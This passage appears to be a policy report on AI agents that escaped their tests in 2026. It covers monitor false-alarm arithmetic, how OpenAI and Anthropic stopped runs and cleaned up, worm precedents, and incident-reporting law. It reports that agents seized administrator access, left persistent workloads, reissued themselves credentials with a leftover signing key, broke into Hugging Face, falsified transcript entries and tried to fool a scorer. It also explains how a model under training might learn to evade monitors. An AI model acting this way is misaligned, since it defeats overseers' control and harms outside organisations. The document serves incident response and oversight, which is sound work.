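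METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests that wider monitoring would help. None of the agents in its list took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence in their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that successfully hid its actions would be much less likely to appear in the list.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a developer has 100,000 agent runs a day. Five go out of bounds, and a monitor catches all five. If the monitor also flags 1% of the harmless runs, it produces about 1,000 false alerts a day, and one alert in 201 is real. If it flags 0.01% of the harmless runs, it produces about ten false alerts a day, and one alert in three is real.

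At half an hour per alert, the first monitor creates about 500 hours of work a day. Handling that requires 21 people on duty at all times, or nearly 90 full-time staff. The second monitor creates less than eight hours of work a day, but alerts also arrive at night. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time staff. Reducing false alarms further would not lower that minimum.

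A reviewer who dismissed every alert from the first monitor would be right 99.5% of the time and would miss all five real events. Reviewers at Anthropic made a related mistake when an automated system flagged faulty training environments. They dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A team can also occasionally plant harmless fake incidents to check that its reviewers still recognise them.

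These rates are for whole runs, but a live monitor checks every action, and one wrong flag may end the run. If a run has 2,000 actions and errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per run means the monitor can wrongly flag only about one action in 20 million. Errors probably cluster in certain kinds of task, though, so correcting the monitor's instructions for those tasks could remove many errors at once.

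A second monitor can reread whatever the first one flags. If it wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless runs it sees, it cuts 1,000 false alerts to ten, but only if the two monitors make different mistakes. The second monitor can also discard real events. If it recognises 90% of them, the team will miss one about every two days. Anthropic uses a second stage like this, which leaves about 50 agent transcripts a week for people to read, according to ai.rud.is.

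### Who can stop a run, and when

OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, so the company changed its rules as well as its monitors. OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

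Under the second half of this rule, staff need proof of a false alarm to continue a run, rather than proof of harm to stop it. The rule still depends on people, since the first half-hour is a goal and the pause is an expectation. OpenAI is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

On 19 July, responders began to stop runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The new rule would have required a pause within about an hour, but an agent can still take many actions in that time. Anthropic gives a range of 10 to 34 hours for its incidents, over which a run of 1,881 actions would average roughly 55 to 190 actions an hour. The Insider reports that OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a system that stops a model in 35 seconds. If so, most of the remaining delay is the time people take to decide.

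Anthropic's automatic block removes that delay for the actions it recognises. During training, however, a model that loses its reward whenever the monitor stops it may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the training version of its classifier to avoid this, but does not describe the change.

Stopping has a cost whether or not the alert is real. If a stop costs C, an unstopped release would cost H, and the alert has probability p of being real, stopping is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C. Suppose a release would cost $10 million on average, stopping one run costs $10,000, and stopping a whole cluster costs $1 million. Stopping the run is then worthwhile if p is above 0.1%, and stopping the cluster is worthwhile if p is above 10%.

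With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probability p that an alert is real is about 0.5%, which is enough to justify automatically stopping one run but not the whole cluster. With a rate of 0.01%, p is about 33%, which justifies both. Even then, ten false alerts a day could halt the cluster for five hours if each pause lasted 30 minutes, and managers would be tempted to switch the rule off. A reasonable compromise is to stop the flagged run automatically and let the person on duty decide whether to stop the rest. If the agents share a password or a service, that person should act sooner, because other agents may already have what the first one found.

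Real pauses have often lasted much longer than half an hour. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built the classifier, and some were still paused at the end of August. In February, it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from an earlier saved version. If a team saves a model or a long run frequently, a wrong stop loses only the work done since the last save. Wrong stops can also distort an evaluation. A monitor will probably stop more of the runs in which the model tries hardest, so the remaining results may understate what the model can do.

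### From halting the runs to telling those affected

Once responders take an alert seriously, they should halt every related run, including runs of other models that use the same services or credentials. In July, the agents that regained administrator access at OpenAI were from a separate run with a different model. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, when it saw that a model might have been online, a day before it confirmed its first three incidents.

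Stopping an agent does not stop programs it has already installed elsewhere, so responders also have to cut off access. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's team shut down six workloads agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. It then temporarily blocked all outbound connections from the research sandboxes. Responders have to close routes into the network too. Agents had created public entry points that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet.

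Before deleting anything, responders should copy the logs, transcripts and disks to a place that agents cannot reach. OpenAI preserved files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and the Hugging Face credentials among them helped connect the two companies' investigations. OpenAI seems to have preserved less in its earlier response. Its report says staff saved the package service's storage on 5 July, but the company told METR that the rebuild erased all the messages. The two statements may concern different parts of the system. Teams should still check that the copy is complete and readable before wiping the original.

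Responders then have to revoke every credential an agent could have seen and replace the signing keys used to issue new credentials. An agent that still has a signing key can issue itself a new credential after each revocation, as OpenAI's agents did in July with a leftover key.

The next step is to rebuild the affected systems. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage. This takes longer than deleting suspicious files but does not depend on finding all of them. Old backups may also be contaminated. Agents had been leaving files in the package service since April, so restoring a backup from June could have brought some of them back.

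Locking down the weights prevents anyone from restarting the model. OpenAI moved the prototype's model family to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing encryption keys. To do this quickly, a developer needs an up-to-date list of every saved version and derivative before an incident. The version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July had little traffic, so monitoring activity was a poor substitute for such a list.

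Affected organisations should be notified before the investigation is complete, because an attacker could still use an exposed password. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and sent notices the following Monday. A notice is most useful if it includes times, account names and network addresses that recipients can look for in their own logs. Anthropic gave details of this kind to the team that runs the public software registry. Notices to authorities follow separate rules.

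Restarting a stopped run requires a separate decision. OpenAI now considers each workload individually and sets conditions for its network access, prompts and monitoring. In July, it did not treat shutting down the most dangerous hacking evaluation as sufficient reason to resume the lower-risk ones.

### Searching for earlier cases

The same fault may have caused other releases that nobody noticed. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts because the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly. It later found that this search had missed a whole set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which included the January incident. Reading the first 141,000 more carefully would not have revealed that incident, because the mistake was in choosing which transcripts to read.

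Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of agents that other agents had started. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work.

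The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring but does not prove that there were no others. A search with a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known cases may also have been easier to find, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The initial scan could have missed harm that left no visible sign of internet access, and the Claude model in the second stage may share some blind spots with the models it was reviewing.

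Searching for past misuse also depends on saved records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a different failure, in which a single setting switched off both the blocking of dangerous biology questions and the logging of flagged conversations. It affected contractors who helped to train Anthropic's models and lasted about 11 months. Anthropic still had transcripts, so it could have Claude Sonnet 5 review the exchanges afterwards. The review flagged 1,197 of them, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams. ai.rud.is adds that only 62 of the flagged exchanges were not part of authorised safety testing, and that Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Blocking and logging need separate switches so that one mistake cannot disable both.

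### When weights or self-propagating code are loose

The measures so far require the developer to control the machines on which the model runs, and the developer loses that control once someone else has the weights. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but the model remained easy to find. After such a leak, the developer can still help defenders decide what to fix first by telling them what the model can do and which software weaknesses it is good at exploiting.

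Self-propagating software is sometimes easier to stop because its copies depend on something defenders can control. In May 2017, the researcher Marcus Hutchins slowed the WannaCry worm within hours by registering a web address. The worm checked this address before running and quit if it got an answer. Hutchins had registered it to track infections and did not know it would stop them. Registering the address did not restore files the worm had already locked.

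In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers that sent instructions to Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to distribute other malicious software. The police then used those servers to distribute an update that made Emotet delete itself from infected machines that April. An AI program that calls a commercial model would have a similar weak point, because the provider could close its accounts, but one that carries its own model and makes its own decisions might have none.

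A worm can stay on infected machines after its makers lose control of it. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, contacted a changing list of web addresses for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers registered many of the addresses first, which largely kept its makers from using the infected machines. But Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. Slow removal might be tolerable for an abandoned worm, but an AI system could keep adapting on machines that their owners had not cleaned.

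Defenders who release a self-spreading program to remove unwanted software can disrupt networks themselves. In 2003, someone released Welchia, a worm that deleted the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's fix for the weakness Blaster used. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps. An AI system designed to find and remove another would carry the same risk, and its behavior might be harder to predict.

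METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives some idea of how hard removal would have been early this year. It examined "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents inside four leading developers could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security measures. The assessment is weak evidence about current models because METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months, and because it predates the summer's incidents.

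Published emergency plans are much less detailed about what to do after containment has failed. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, recommend that governments and developers prepare to detect such an event, escalate it to senior decision-makers and contain it. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers last resorts such as shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse and using other AI software against the rogue system. It finds serious drawbacks in all of them. For example, a global internet shutdown would also cut off hospitals and the people trying to organise the response.

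| Recovery step | Closest precedent | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the original run and secure the remaining weights | OpenAI's response in July 2026 | Doing this while copies spread outside the company |
| Close the accounts through which copies use commercial models | Ordinary suspension of abusive accounts | Finding many stolen accounts at several companies within hours |
| Seize or block the source of the copies' instructions | Emotet and Conficker | Stopping copies that carry their own model and need no instructions |
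| Fix the weakness and clean infected machines | Conficker and other worms | Keeping up with software that finds new weaknesses during the clean-up |
| Recall leaked weights | Meta's takedown requests, which failed | Confirming that no copy remains |
| Shut down data centres or parts of the internet | Local and national internet shutdowns | Coordinating this across countries and restoring service without restarting the software |

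A developer can rehearse some of these steps without releasing anything dangerous. For example, it could ask cloud companies to find and close planted test accounts, and time how long the companies take in the middle of the night.

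## Who must be told and who checks

A developer that has stopped an accidental release and warned the victims may also have to report it to a government. In the United States, the states impose most of these duties. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) lists a federal bill on tracking AI safety incidents, introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026 and sent to committee.

### California and New York

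California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including models they have not released. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

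1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

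A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

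The developer must report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". If there is "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can enforce.

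A California State Assembly committee analysis records late amendments that weakened the bill by limiting some categories of reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm" and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. As a result, the first category does not require anyone to report the theft of a model's weights until someone is hurt, and by then it may be impossible to recover the copies.

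New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, so it creates no reporting duty in December 2026. It will require the same four pieces of information but set a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. Accounts of the version signed in December 2025 differ on when the 72 hours begin. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that they begin when a company determines that an incident occurred, whereas City & State New York (2025) reports that a reasonable belief is enough. Under the second account, companies would have to report while still investigating. An amendment published by the New York State Senate has since replaced the act's whole text, so developers need to check the new wording before January.

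### European rules and data-breach laws

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching it until 2 August 2026. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

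The accompanying code of practice gives developers two days to make a first report of a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of serious harm. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. One gap is that the Act generally exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market.

Ordinary data-breach laws long predate these rules. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation responsible for personal data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. California gives businesses 30 calendar days to tell residents that an unauthorised person has acquired certain unencrypted personal data.

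These duties fall on whoever holds the data, so after the July intrusion they would apply to Hugging Face, not OpenAI. They are of little use if the victim doesn't know about the breach. The two victims that Anthropic reached after its incidents had noticed nothing, so their deadlines would not have started until Anthropic contacted them.

### Testing the rules on July and on a near miss

The table shows how each rule applies to the July intrusion and to OpenAI's November near miss, in which an agent wrote scripts to copy emails but never ran them.

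| Rule | July intrusion | Email scripts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Doubtful; a state official said no | Almost certainly not, since nobody was harmed and the scripts never ran |
| RAISE Act | Not in force | Not in force |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code; doubtful for the unreleased prototype | Probably not, because no harm followed |
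| GDPR | Yes for Hugging Face, if the breach exposed personal data and put people at risk | No, unless the agent had already seen data it should not have |
| California's data-breach law | Yes for Hugging Face, if agents took the listed kinds of data | No, because nobody acquired the email |

According to KQED, it was still unclear in July whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had downloaded some private data, but who must be told under the two data-breach laws depends on what that data contained.

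SB 53 is the hardest to apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) rule out the first three categories because the intrusion caused no known injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies only if all three of its conditions are met.

The first is deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have used every available means to solve their tasks. METR later reported that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. This strengthens the case for deception, because OpenAI could use those transcripts to see what the agents had done. The agents also tried to fool the scorer, but this is weaker evidence because a scorer measures results and may not count as a control.

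The second condition is probably met. The law excludes incidents during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering any incident during an evaluation.

The third condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the most doubtful. The law does not say what the increase should be measured against. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, so it could argue that the attack only confirmed a known danger. Someone arguing for a report could answer that hundreds of agents had carried out a real cyberattack without supervision, which the law lists as a route to catastrophe.

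Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports. Mission Local also quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who chairs the committee that held the hearing, as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". California's attorney general has announced an investigation.

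A duty to report the intrusion would have done little to speed up disclosure, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July, the day after it linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July under a 72-hour rule, 25 July under the European code and 4 August under SB 53. A duty to report the earlier failure could have made more difference. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over its package service, so a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 8 July, two days before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials. None of the four SB 53 categories clearly covers that takeover, since it hurt nobody.

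OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" might cover near misses, but the quoted passage is about monitoring, which doesn't necessarily include a duty to tell anyone.

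### Four kinds of outside check

A report contains what the company knows and chooses to include. Outsiders can find out more if they are allowed to look for themselves. Existing and proposed arrangements differ greatly in how much access they give.

METR's reviews are voluntary, so OpenAI and Anthropic each had to agree to the terms, and METR could not have forced either company to hand over a document. At OpenAI, METR's investigators could examine only the 18 days of activity from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. The review lasts eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR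 as much time as METR thinks necessary.

Outside evaluators embedded in a company could see problems while there is still time to act. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An evaluator present on 27 June could have asked why the on-call staff were letting the run continue. The evaluator's contract would determine whether they could have stopped the run or told anyone outside the company. Evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise a company if they work beside its staff every day and need its goodwill to stay.

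Illinois' law, SB 315, includes annual audits and defines critical safety incidents in the same way as California's. According to another California State Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 would also have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. An audit of this kind is only as demanding as the protocol, and OpenAI's published framework, for instance, did not make clear whether its safeguards against misaligned behaviour applied to the July test.

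The timing of an audit also matters. The first file was left in OpenAI's package service on 20 April, and the decisive alert came 90 days later, on 19 July. An auditor who checked only the systems' current state, on one random day in the year, would have had about a one in four chance of arriving in that period. An auditor who also read the year's security alerts could have found the problem afterwards, but probably too late to protect Hugging Face.

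California may get more outside checks. The legislature approved SB 813, a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) urge the state to strengthen its system of evaluators and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

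Licensing gives outsiders the most power. In the US Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it can hold any listed pathogen. The FBI checks its staff, and federal inspectors visit before approving the registration. They return when it comes up for renewal every three years, often visit unannounced in between, and investigate releases. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, report that by 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations. By late 2021, it had also prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments.

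Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has probably reduced risk. Inspectors found violations and acted on them, but the figures do not measure how many accidents this prevented. The Army's Dugway laboratory unknowingly shipped live anthrax spores while the programme was running. The programme also works from a list of known pathogens, so it can miss a newly engineered one. Canada avoids part of this problem by also requiring a licence and a risk assessment for potentially dangerous work with new organisms. An AI licence would need something similar, because a list of dangerous models would be out of date within months. AI specialists would have to do the inspecting, and governments have found them hard to hire.

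| Form of check | What outsiders can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review after an incident | The records, dates and staff that the company agrees to | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Current work, within limits set by the company | Nothing, unless their contract lets them stop a run or publish |
| Annual audit required by law | Mainly whether the company follows its own written rules | The company must accept the audit; a regulator has to enforce any changes |
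| Licensing with inspection | Sites and records, sometimes without notice | Inspectors can refuse, suspend or revoke permission to do the work |

### The case for reporting near misses

Aviation provides the best-known argument for reporting near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United warned its own pilots, but the United States had no national system for warning pilots at other airlines until 1976.

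AI developers also share hazards. A misconfiguration at one testing company exposed evaluations by four developers, and a warning from the first to find it could have protected the other three. But a reporting duty begins only when somebody notices a problem, and Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August. Near-miss reporting and inspection therefore work better together, because an inspector who tested the connection from inside the sandbox could have found the fault without waiting for a report.

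A regulator also needs the power to act on what it learns. If OpenAI had reported the package-service takeover to Cal OES by 8 July, SB 53 would have let the agency review the report and pass it to other officials, but not halt the tests.

### Objections and confidential reporting

Companies reasonably worry that a report will expose trade secrets or reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers. SB 53 partly addresses this concern. The section reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and Cal OES will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. But anonymity is hard to preserve when so few companies build such models, and the report may contain very little if Cal OES judges other incidents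 as it judged the July intrusion.

Too much secrecy would also defeat the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports kept inside a state agency impose the full burden of reporting but bring little of the benefit. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't cover the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send Cal OES, normally every three months. It would be better to send technical details directly to the companies that need to fix something, and to publish those details after the fix.

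The reporting workload depends on which incidents companies must report. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly examining tens of thousands of security incidents. If 20,000 of these each required a form that took an hour to complete, the forms alone would occupy ten people for a year. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and, for urgent ones, a brief notice followed by a full account once the company has dealt with the problem. The urgent category could be limited to cases where an agent gained access or administrator rights that its task did not permit. This would include the takeover OpenAI found on 5 July but exclude thousands of failed attempts.

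The most serious objection to a duty to report incidents is that a company that fears punishment can avoid discovering them by not looking. OpenAI's disclosure in July led to an investigation by the attorney general, and other companies will have noticed. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum standards for risk assessment, so that a company cannot escape the duty by assessing less.

The American aviation system deals with this fear by separating reports from enforcement. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, receives the reports and removes names before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often such errors happen, but the descriptions still reveal hazards.

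That protection mainly covers individuals, such as pilots, whereas AI incident laws put the duty on companies. Staff who see a near miss need protection too. SB 53 shields certain employees who disclose serious risks, but late amendments removed contractors. The gap is significant because an outside contractor built the exercises that went wrong at four developers.

A confidential reporting system for AI developers would also need to limit immunity, so that a company could not report a hazard and then ignore it. Under that limit, OpenAI could have reported the takeover of its package service without penalty, but it would have had no protection for what happened after it restarted the tests with the same service still connected to the internet.
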